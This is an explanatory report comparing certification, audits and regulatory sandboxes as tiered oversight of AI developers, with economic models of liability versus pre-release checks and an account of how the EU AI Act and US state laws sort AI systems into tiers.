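# Tiered oversight of AI systems: certification, audits and regulatory sandboxes compared

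## What are certification, audits and sandboxes, and what makes oversight tiered?

Tiered oversight of artificial intelligence is regulation in which checks grow stricter as a system's risk rises or as the record of the company behind it worsens. Governments build it mostly from certification, audits and regulatory sandboxes. Certification is a formal finding, usually needed before release, that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. An audit is a structured examination of evidence that ends in a reported conclusion. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. AI regulators borrowed all three from other fields. Certification and auditing have long been used in manufacturing and finance, while sandboxes come from financial technology, where the United Kingdom launched the first one in 2015, according to the Future of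 Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*. Many of the legal definitions now in use come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026.

### Oversight before and after harm

Writers on management and on AI use the word "oversight" loosely. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, found authors treating it as a synonym for control or monitoring, and went back to an older definition: watching over what others do "and not doing things directly". That fits a regulator well. It does not train or run the AI model; it examines what the developer has done and may then step in. (The AI Act also speaks of "human oversight", meaning a person who supervises a running system. That is a separate subject.)

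Lawyers sort checks by when they happen. An ex ante check comes before a product's release or before a harm, and an ex post measure, such as a fine, a recall or a lawsuit, comes after. "Proactive" oversight means that the authority checks before anyone has complained or been hurt. This can include checks after release, such as yearly inspections of a company whose product is already on sale.

Proactive oversight has often arrived late. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, notes that approval of medicines before sale became mandatory only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people. But it also notes that American aviation leaders lobbied for the federal safety law of 1926 because they thought aircraft could not succeed commercially without one. Stricter standards followed after accidents such as the Grand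 Canyon crash of 1956.

### Certification

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, the international bodies that write industrial standards. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the umbrella term "conformity assessment" as demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled. Someone gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, someone reviews it and decides whether it is good enough, and someone then issues a statement that the product conforms.

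The statement is called a declaration if the maker issues it and a certification if a third party does, meaning a body that is independent of the maker and has no interest as a user. ISO/IEC count an internal audit as the company's own even if an outside consultant performs it under the company's control. In everyday usage, "certification" also covers approval by a government agency.

A certificate can lapse. The certifier may also repeat some checks at intervals ("surveillance"), restrict the certificate for a time ("suspension") or revoke it ("withdrawal"). Accreditation is another layer, in which the certifiers themselves are checked for competence and impartiality.

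A certificate is also only as good as the requirements behind it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, a pot can pass and still be dangerous. The problem is worse for AI because technical standards are still developing, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The roadmap, which covers outside checking of AI systems, also warns that certifying the methods of AI assessors too early could imply a consensus that does not exist.

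The AI Act uses "conformity assessment" more narrowly, for the process of showing whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the main role to the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider may assess some systems itself, but for others it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated for the task. In both cases the provider affixes the CE marking, the sign of conformity also found on toys and appliances, so a buyer cannot tell from the mark alone whether an outsider examined the system.

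### Audits

ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far an organisation or product fulfils requirements set beforehand. An audit can therefore find that a company meets most of a standard but falls short on two points, whereas a certifier has to decide yes or no. Auditors normally have no power to stop anything, so any force their reports have comes from a law, a contract or the reaction of readers.

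*Frontier AI Auditing* describes an AI audit as a combination of verification and evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Both depend on access. According to the UK government, assessors may need training data, the model itself, or information about how a company manages and governs its systems, but companies withhold these to protect commercial secrets or because they fear exposing their systems to attack. An auditor's access limits how much confidence the result deserves, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels.

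### Sandboxes

Under the AI Act, a sandbox starts with the company and the authority agreeing on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods of the trial. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites Claudio Novelli and colleagues, who divide the process into pre-testing, testing and post-testing. Before the trial, the authority decides who is eligible. The design questions are how realistic the test and the supervision should be during the trial, and how the company leaves the scheme afterwards.

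Under Article 57 of the Act, reproduced with its amendments in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, authorities may not fine a company for infringing the Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any damage the experiment does to other people. The authority can suspend the testing, temporarily or permanently, if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce.

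Sandboxes work differently elsewhere. Utah can grant up to two years of "regulatory mitigation", which may include exemptions from state law, capped fines and time to fix a breach, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In Singapore's sandbox for generative AI, developers and testers mainly work together to develop common evaluation methods. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) notes that some European sandbox projects centre on legal and procedural advice, while others add structured technical tests. A product that has been through a sandbox may therefore have undergone demanding tests or only received advice.

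The table sets out the typical case of each instrument. Individual laws depart from it.

| | Certification | Audit | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Usually before release, often with repeat checks later | At intervals, or after a major change or incident | Usually before full release, often for three months to two years |
| Who judges | An independent certifier or a government agency | An auditor, ideally independent of the company | The regulator, sometimes with technical experts |
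| Object of the check | A product or management system, against fixed requirements | Records, practices, systems and claims, against stated criteria | A new product's behaviour and legal compliance, under an agreed plan |
| Access | Technical documents, test results, often the product itself | Internal records, staff and systems, in proportion to the confidence sought | The product under trial and regular contact with its developer |
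| Legal effect | Often a condition of sale | A reported conclusion, with further effect only where a law or contract provides it | Temporary relief from fines or some rules, but no general permission to sell |
| On failure | No certificate, or suspension or withdrawal of an existing one | Adverse findings and demands for correction | Changes to the product, or an end to the trial |

### Where they overlap

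In practice the columns overlap, mostly because the same evidence can serve several purposes. Carnahan and Phelps treat tests, inspections and audits as ways of producing evidence, and a declaration or certificate as a statement based on that evidence. For example, a certifier's approval of a company's management system depends on audits that continue for as long as the certificate lasts.

For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machines, the amended AI Act similarly makes an examination of the organisation one of the conditions for clearing the product. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the product's ordinary conformity assessment includes the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, and an assessment of the provider's quality management system must accompany it.

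A sandbox trial can also contribute to certification. When the trial ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and the results. Notified bodies must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their own assessment to a reasonable extent, but they still have to make that assessment. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn from tests, goes further and presents one kind of technical testing environment as the basis for self-assessment, sandboxes and assessment by a notified body. This is still largely a plan. The paper covers the infrastructure that such sharing would need, and the pilot that Buscemi and colleagues ran inside a live sandbox tested only the parts of their software that combine and report results. Those results did contribute to an official exit report.

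### Two senses of "tiered"

In its first sense, "tiered" means that the authority estimates how much harm a system could do and assigns it a level of scrutiny before it has any record. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, collected public comments on this idea and endorsed it as a way to keep obligations in proportion. Its *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) records a suggestion called "baseline plus", under which every system has some duties and riskier systems have more. Systems can be sorted by use, so that one for screening job applicants ranks above a spelling checker, or by how capable the underlying model is. The EU's risk categories sort mainly by use. Some of the NTIA's commenters wanted the most capable models to be certified before release, whatever their use.

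The level of oversight should depend on more than how dangerous a product is. In guidance for US agencies, Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, propose that an agency look for a "confidence point" by weighing the risk and consequences of a product failing the requirements against the cost of proving that it meets them. They stress that this point is an estimate and that no formula yields it. They would ask, among other things, whether lawsuits or penalties already deter bad products, how likely a recall is, and whether the industry has a history of breaking the rules. Two equally dangerous products may therefore deserve different treatment if only one maker can withdraw its product quickly.

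The second sense is escalation, in which scrutiny depends on how a company or product performs. Poor audit results or repeated breaches bring more frequent and intrusive checks, and a clean record may bring fewer. US nuclear inspection works this way.

Sorting relies on a forecast, which may be wrong, but it works from the first day. Escalation relies on observed conduct, which is better evidence but comes too late to prevent a first failure, so escalation alone is inadequate where that failure could be catastrophic. If a regime only sorts, a careless company and a careful one with similar products get the same treatment year after year.

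### A generic ladder

Put together, the instruments form a ladder on which a regulator can place a system at the start and then move it up or down:

1. Self-declaration: the developer checks its own system and signs a statement that it meets the rules. Carnahan and Phelps note that purchasers and regulators generally accept this where the consequences of a breach are low, where suitable penalties exist, or where bad products are easy to remove from the market.
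2. Baseline audit: an outside auditor examines the developer's records and practices at intervals, against a standard common to the industry.
3. Outside certification: the developer may not release the system until an independent body has found that it meets the requirements.
4. Intensive supervised testing: the authority sets or agrees the conditions, limits and stopping rules of a trial, and watches it.
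5. Refusal of release: the authority forbids the system, or forbids it until the developer has removed a particular danger.

The steps can be cumulative, so a company on the third may still face the audits of the second. Real regimes also skip some steps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sets criteria for judging how countries verify AI, lists official schemes (including voluntary ones), compulsory assessment before use and periodic reassessment afterwards as separate items, and a country may have any one without the others. Another of its criteria is whether authorities have published any conclusions on specific systems, which helps show whether a scheme operates in practice.

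The fourth step, supervised testing, is a stricter tier only when the authority can require it. Buscemi and colleagues describe the AI Act as running from self-assessment through third-party assessment to supervised testing in sandboxes, but companies enter EU sandboxes voluntarily. Small firms often have good reason to do so, since they get free access and legal advice.

### Model, product and organisation

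A check can cover an AI model, an AI system or the organisation behind either. The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products, from AI systems, which people use. For example, a large language model is a general-purpose model, while a hospital's tool for summarising patient records, built on that model, is a system. Different companies often provide the model and the system.

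*Auditing large language models* (2023), an early blueprint, separates three kinds of audit. Governance audits examine the developer's processes, model audits examine the model's own properties, and application audits examine products built on it. The paper argues that these audits give effective assurance only when somebody coordinates them. Each audit alone leaves gaps. Tests on the model cannot show how a particular hospital will use it, and a check on the hospital's tool will probably miss what a criminal could do with the same model. An inspector who finds excellent safety procedures at the developer has learned something about how it works but has not yet tested anything it makes.

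*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that audits should prioritize model developers, because one improvement there benefits every product further down the chain. It also argues that an audit of a company that builds on a model is fully credible only if the model itself has been audited. It concedes that checks on particular uses are still necessary.

Responsibility can pass from one company to another along that chain. If a second company changes an existing AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the AI Act treats that company as the new provider and makes it responsible for the conformity assessment. Since the amendments of July 2026, the original provider has had to give the new one technical documentation, a warning of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The one exception to this duty to cooperate is when the original provider has clearly specified that its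 system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

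## When is it better to check before release than to penalise harm afterwards?

The upper steps of that ladder make every company pay for checks, including the many whose products would never have hurt anyone. A legislature could instead let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm they cause. The main legal tool for this is tort liability, which lets injured people sue whoever injured them for compensation. Expecting to pay also gives a company a reason to take care before any harm occurs. Economists have studied whether that reason is strong enough since the 1980s.

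### Shavell's four determinants

Most work on this question goes back to Steven Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a journal in 1984) compares the two approaches on four points.

One factor is whether the company or the regulator understands the risk better. Liability leaves each company to choose its own precautions, which works well if the company knows more. Regulators tend to know more when judging a risk takes medical or ecological expertise. For AI, the advantage is probably split, because a developer knows its own model best but a government may know more about how much that model's advice would help someone planning an attack.

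The threat of a lawsuit also deters a company less if the company can't pay for all the harm it causes or is unlikely to be sued. It has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond what it can pay for. It may avoid being sued because nobody can trace the harm to its source, because the harm takes decades to appear, or because each victim loses too little to go to court.

Administrative cost, the last determinant, favours liability. Courts act only after harm, whereas a regulator has to check everyone, including those who are careful. In a later paper, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell adds that courts should therefore tend to examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. The saving matters less for the most capable AI models, since only a few companies train them.

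### When liability makes a company careful

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts ability to pay and escape from suit into a formula. There a company chooses how much to spend on care. The reasoning is easier to follow for a single precaution that the company either takes or skips. It takes the precaution if

q(p₀ − p₁) · min(H, A) > c

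Liability gives a company a financial reason to take a precaution when q(p₀ − p₁)min(H, A) > c. Here c is the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of an accident without and with it, H is the harm an accident would do, A is the company's assets, and q is the probability that victims sue successfully after an accident. The formula uses min(H, A), the smaller of harm and assets, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. Society gains from the precaution whenever (p₀ − p₁)H > c. The two conditions are the same only if a successful suit is certain (q = 1) and the company could pay for all the harm (A ≥ H).

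Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.1%. It reduces the expected harm to society by $90 million, which is more than it costs. But a company with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that. Even if victims are certain to sue and win, the precaution reduces the company's expected liability by only $9 million, so the company skips it.

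That company would need about $5.6 billion in assets before liability alone gave it enough reason to take the precaution. Even a company with the full $10 billion would save only $45 million on average if it had a 50% chance of facing a successful suit, and the precaution costs more than that.

The formula assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care pays nothing, so the reward for care is larger. In the example, the reward is $10 million instead of $9 million, but the conclusion is the same.

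### Optimistic developers

The probabilities in the formula are the company's own estimates. If a company with $10 billion believes the risk is a fifth of its true size, it expects the precaution to save $18 million instead of $90 million, and again it does not take it. Raising damages to match the true harm would not solve this problem, because the company already expects to pay in full for any accident that happens.

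*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that sells an AI product to households, where the harm to bystanders grows with the number of users. If the developer and society agree about the risk, a charge equal to the actual harm makes the developer test and release the product as society would want. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects a smaller charge and releases products that society would hold back. A developer that is sure its product is harmless ignores liability altogether. The regulator could instead levy a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm, but it would have to adjust the tax for each developer's beliefs, and developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

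Guerreiro and colleagues propose a solution with two stages. The regulator first permits either full release or a test on a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. It does not need to know what the developer believes. Companies sometimes restrict release themselves, and the researchers cite Anthropic, which in April 2026 released its Claude Mythos model to a limited group first. In their model, though, a developer left to itself tests on too many people and releases too readily.

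An important limitation is that the result measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's optimism is correct, the same procedure blocks useful products. The conclusion also depends on the set-up. An earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), found that approval alone was insufficient and that the best policy combined mandatory testing with liability. Neither version supports relying on liability alone. In the 2026 paper, however, Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability performs well where developers know much more than regulators, both mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce damages.

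### When a check is worth its cost

The failure of liability does not by itself justify a check before release, because checks also make mistakes. A check pays for itself if

πsH > (1 − π)fB + D

where π is the probability that a product has a dangerous fault, s is the probability that the check detects such a fault, and H is the harm that a faulty product would do. On the other side, f is the false-alarm rate, meaning the probability that the check blocks a sound product, B is the value lost by blocking one, and D is the cost of delay and testing.

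When dangerous faults are rare, a check is worthwhile only if H is very large or f is very small. If one product in a thousand is dangerous, 999 sound ones risk a false alarm for each dangerous one. A poor test is worse than no test, because it catches little and still imposes D. B depends on the procedure as well as the product, because a developer that can appeal or make a quick repair loses some months of sales instead of the whole market.

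The two formulas also interact. If liability already makes companies careful, fewer faulty products reach the regulator, so π falls and the check prevents less harm. H should include only the harm done before anyone could recall the product. The case for checking in advance is therefore strongest where the harm is large and fast, recall is impossible, and liability is weak.

Liability can also stop good products. In a paper on the pace of AI adoption, Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. That loss belongs in the comparison along with B.

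### Why regulation and liability can be complements

A government can both check AI systems before release and penalise harm afterwards. In Shavell's model, companies differ in how much harm they could do, but the regulator cannot tell them apart, so it has to set one standard for all. That standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Under liability, a company that could do more harm has more to lose, so it spends more on care, at least until the harm exceeds its assets.

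In his numerical example of how regulation and liability combine, the harm from an accident varies evenly across companies from $10,000 to $100,000. If the regulator acts alone, the best it can do is make every company spend $86.12 on care. The table shows the results when companies can also be held liable.

| Company's assets | Chance of suit | Better instrument if used alone | Best standard if both apply |
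|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

The regulator can set a lower standard in the first two rows, because the dangerous companies will exceed it anyway for fear of lawsuits. With a standard of $70, only companies that could do less than about $13,000 of harm have to spend more than they would have chosen. In the last row, liability is so weak that no company does more than the regulator requires. A catastrophic AI accident resembles the last row, since the harm could far exceed any developer's assets. For everyday harms, such as bad advice to a customer, most AI companies are probably nearer the first row.

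Shavell's argument depends on companies being unable to pay damages or avoiding lawsuits. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) finds that liability and regulation can be complements even without these problems, because the law is uncertain. Under a negligence rule, a court decides after the accident how much care would have been reasonable, so the company has to guess beforehand.

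The working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), models a company that chooses its level of care x to minimise, in slightly different notation, C(x) + R(x)L(x). C is the cost of care, L is the expected loss from accidents, and R is the probability that a court finds x too low. More care makes accidents rarer or milder, but the company counts that benefit only in proportion to R, and so gives it less weight than society does. More care also makes a finding of negligence less likely, which is a private benefit on top of the social one.

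Whether companies take too much care or too little depends on how uncertain the legal standard is. They take too much when they know roughly what a court will demand, as with car accidents, because a little extra care then greatly reduces their risk of being held liable. When the standard is very uncertain, a little extra care hardly changes their odds in court, so they take too little. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as their example of a technology with such an uncertain standard, and AI is an obvious candidate now.

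A minimum safety rule corrects the second case. The company knows that no court will accept less than the legal minimum, so it revises its guess upwards and takes more care. The regulator should set the minimum below the ideal level and rely on fear of liability to make companies take the remaining care. It should set the minimum at the ideal level only if no suit could succeed. If companies are already overcautious, any minimum that affects them makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that the argument needs one more premise, which they describe as mild.

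*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* starts from a different premise, that money cannot fully compensate for death or serious injury, and also finds that the best policy may combine liability with regulation.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The models above mostly assume that a company or regulator already knows the risk or can estimate it. With a new technology, both learn about the risk over time. If a release is irreversible, going slower has an "option value", because a regulator can still permit the technology later but may be unable to withdraw it once it is released. For example, once an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are published, nobody can recall the copies.

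The value of that option depends on how people learn about the harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns over time. They find that adoption should be gradual and usually speed up later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harm only by using a technology, and reaches nearly the opposite advice. In its model, either of two competing technologies may turn out to be harmful. Banning one stops everyone from learning about it and pushes them towards the other, whose risks are just as uncertain. Liability lets use continue while making companies account for possible harm, and it outperforms advance restrictions in many of the paper's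 scenarios. These results apply less well to catastrophes, because the model assumes that users can switch technologies freely between periods and that the harm is at most twice the gain from a single step of technical progress.

In Gans's model, use without incident lowers the estimated chance that a technology is harmful. If that chance starts at 50% and half the economy uses the technology for a period without incident, it falls to one in three. This reasoning is sound if harm tends to show up early. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) examines what can go wrong when harms are rare and extreme, like a pandemic or a market crash. Each month without harm makes the developer slightly more confident, just enough to continue, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop. The paper calls this "weak optimism" and shows that it can lead to unlimited losses under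 a simple tax on development.

One proposal is a hard cap on how far development may go, which its proponents liken to a regulatory sandbox. The developer pays a fixed fee to enter and nothing more below the cap, where it is free to respond to what it learns. Because the developer is keener than the regulator to continue, the regulator would also want to stop whenever the developer does. At the cap, the developer's confidence no longer counts. The regulator moves the cap only when its own beliefs change, so its expertise is important.

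A second paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), combines learning by use with learning by waiting. The best rule becomes an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Within the limits of the model, this rule gives the best guaranteed result however the company learns and however far its interests diverge from society's. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, which matters because companies may count on the regulator backing down. Slower scaling also allows time to develop protective measures, and the result still holds when the model includes this.

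These theorems describe the form of a good rule but don't give a figure for the cap. They also assume that the regulator can measure how far a technology has advanced and enforce the limit. Irreversibility does not always call for a gradual approach. In the irreversible case of the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the regulator has no second decision that a test could inform, so it permits products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbids the rest.

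### Is liability enough on its own?

Several legal scholars would put liability at the centre of AI policy. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability directly addresses the core policy problem of the most advanced AI. Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in Lawfare that tort law has an important but subsidiary role, and who would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) criticised the draft AI Act's rules on data quality and human oversight and proposed liability as the key mechanism, carefully divided between developers and the companies that deploy their systems.

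Shavell's determinants make a good case for liability when harms are modest and traceable. Liability works less well when victims cannot prove what happened or do not know that anything happened. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) notes that AI's harms can go unnoticed and are hard to measure. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was never adopted, both acknowledge that people harmed by AI have trouble proving their cases.

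Courts could reduce some of these difficulties. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that negligence law borrow a "malfunction doctrine" similar to the one in product liability. Such changes would raise q, the chance that a suit succeeds, but would not help when the company cannot pay.

For that problem, the Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* suggests that when a system does limited harm in a way that reveals a much larger danger, the court should hold the developer liable for having created the larger risk. In the example above, these smaller cases would have to add more than $41 million to what the company expects to pay if it skips the precaution. That is possible, but only if small accidents happen before the large one and resemble it.

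Insurance is another possible way to address the weaknesses of liability, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes it as the means by which liability operates in practice. An insurer that will have to pay for harm has a reason to demand precautions. But according to Guerreiro and colleagues, major insurers have recently sought to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. A law could make insurance compulsory, but that would be a condition imposed in advance, so anyone who supports it accepts part of the argument for regulation.

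Regulation alone is also insufficient, because no test before release will anticipate every harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* makes this point about harms that appear only in real-world use. Someone still has to compensate the victims of those harms.

### Should compliance protect a company from lawsuits?

Companies that have passed a demanding check often want a liability shield in return, which is a rule that bars some or all lawsuits against a company that has met the regulator's requirements. Supporters of these shields argue that a lay jury should not overrule an expert agency. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, asks in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* why juries and judges routinely find safety problems in products that specialist regulators have deemed safe. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he lists products and activities that American law already protects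 with waivers, including Covid vaccines and rocket launches, and warns that tort liability could halt innovation in software.

Economic theory also offers a case for checking before release. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) consider courts that make mistakes. A careful company that might still lose in court may decide not to launch a useful product, and regulation that reduces this risk can leave society better off. This result holds only if regulators and judges both make mistakes about which precautions a company should take. Otherwise, an ordinary negligence rule does as well as any combination of regulation and litigation.

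A full shield from liability, however, stops the two instruments from complementing each other. In the first row of the table, the regulator can set the standard as low as $70 because the more dangerous companies fear lawsuits and spend more. With a shield, they cut back to $70. The regulator then has to raise the standard to $86.12 for everyone, including companies that pose little risk, and the outcome is worse than under liability alone. A shield is therefore easiest to defend where the regulator knows the right level of care for each product, which is rarely the case with AI, where technical standards are still immature.

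Shields also depart from the usual rule. When Shavell wrote, the general legal principle was that meeting regulatory requirements did not make a company immune from lawsuits. The AI Act follows a similar principle even in its sandboxes, where participants remain liable for damage.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out his plan for AI legislation in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He disagrees with those who think liability is enough to ensure safety, and wants regulation "in addition to" existing liability rules. He also writes that regulation should not weaken existing tort liability and that compliance should not protect a company from it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's position carries some weight because his own company would face both burdens, although it is also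 one of the firms best able to afford them.

Amodei's position is close to what Shavell and Kolstad and colleagues recommend, but he would hold companies responsible when they fail to exercise reasonable care. Under this negligence rule, companies would still have to guess what a court will call reasonable, though published standards can make this easier to predict. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which may differ from common practice, so even a voluntary framework such as NIST's for managing AI risk may carry legal weight. A court could treat compliance with such standards as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. This would give careful companies some protection, and a company that knew of a danger the regulator had missed would still have a reason to fix it.

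## How are AI systems sorted into tiers?

Sorting partly solves the problem in Shavell's model, where one standard has to fit every company. The regulator picks a trait it can observe that roughly tracks danger, then sets a different standard for each group. AI laws and proposals sort systems by their purpose, the amount of computation used to train them, the size of their developer, or their performance on tests of dangerous abilities. Any of these criteria can put a harmless system in a strict tier or a dangerous one in a light tier, so most regimes combine several.

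### Intended use

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by intended use, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk.

| Category | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, "nudification" apps | Nobody may sell or use the system in the EU |
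| High-risk | CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring, AI in robot-assisted surgery | Conformity assessment before sale, and further duties afterwards |
| Transparency | Chatbots, image generators | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content |
| Minimal | Spam filters and most other systems | No specific duties |

A system's tier can depend as much on where it is used as on the technology. The Act bans software that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, but generally treats it as high-risk elsewhere. Eight of the Act's nine bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026.

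The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers, in which case the high-risk rules apply from August 2028. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, in which case the rules apply from December 2027.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, it covers only a short list of uses. The employment list, for example, includes software that filters job applications but not software that books interview rooms.

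Even a listed use is not always high-risk. Article 6 of the Act lets a provider argue that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard format.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft.
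- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. One example is a tool that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating or indexing documents.

A system that profiles people always stays high-risk. Profiling means using personal data to automatically evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Most tools that rank job applicants do this, so they cannot use the exemption.

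The provider makes this judgment itself. It must document its reasoning before selling the system and show it to the authorities on request, but it does not need their approval beforehand. The May 2026 political agreement to amend the Act also included a duty to register systems in an EU database, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). Registration gives authorities a list of systems to check. If they disagree with a provider, they can require it to meet the high-risk rules, and they can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

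Sorting by use suits products with one job but works poorly for a general-purpose model, because customers may use the same model to write poems, screen tenants or look for ways into a bank's network. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models and, in practice, sorts them first by training compute.

### Training compute

Training compute is a convenient measure for a law because a developer can estimate it before training begins. For language models, a common estimate is

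C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) in use at each step, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scores for its answers, adds to this.

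That example would exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Article 51 of the AI Act puts a general-purpose model in a stricter tier, for "systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model above the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter tier, for example because very many businesses use it.

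The US state laws set their threshold ten times higher and use it as a definition instead of a presumption. They define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer cannot get such a model exempted by showing that it is harmless, nor can the state include a smaller model on the grounds that it is dangerous.

All of these laws count computation from later training as well as the first training run. California's SB 53 includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same rule. New York's RAISE Act also counts later training, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The EU's count is broader still,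 because the AI Act's recitals also include computation used to generate synthetic training data. The Illinois definition does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that computation used to generate it doesn't count.

### Company size

The three states then divide frontier developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's law originally covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computation for one model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature replaced this test with the revenue test in March 2026.

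Sorting by company size spares smaller companies heavy paperwork they could not afford. In California, frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have to publish a transparency report, but a less demanding one, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Revenue is a poor measure of risk, though. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had no product on sale would face only the lighter duties, even if it had the most capable model in the world. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

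In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal regime that would close part of this gap. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would probably cover the start-up.

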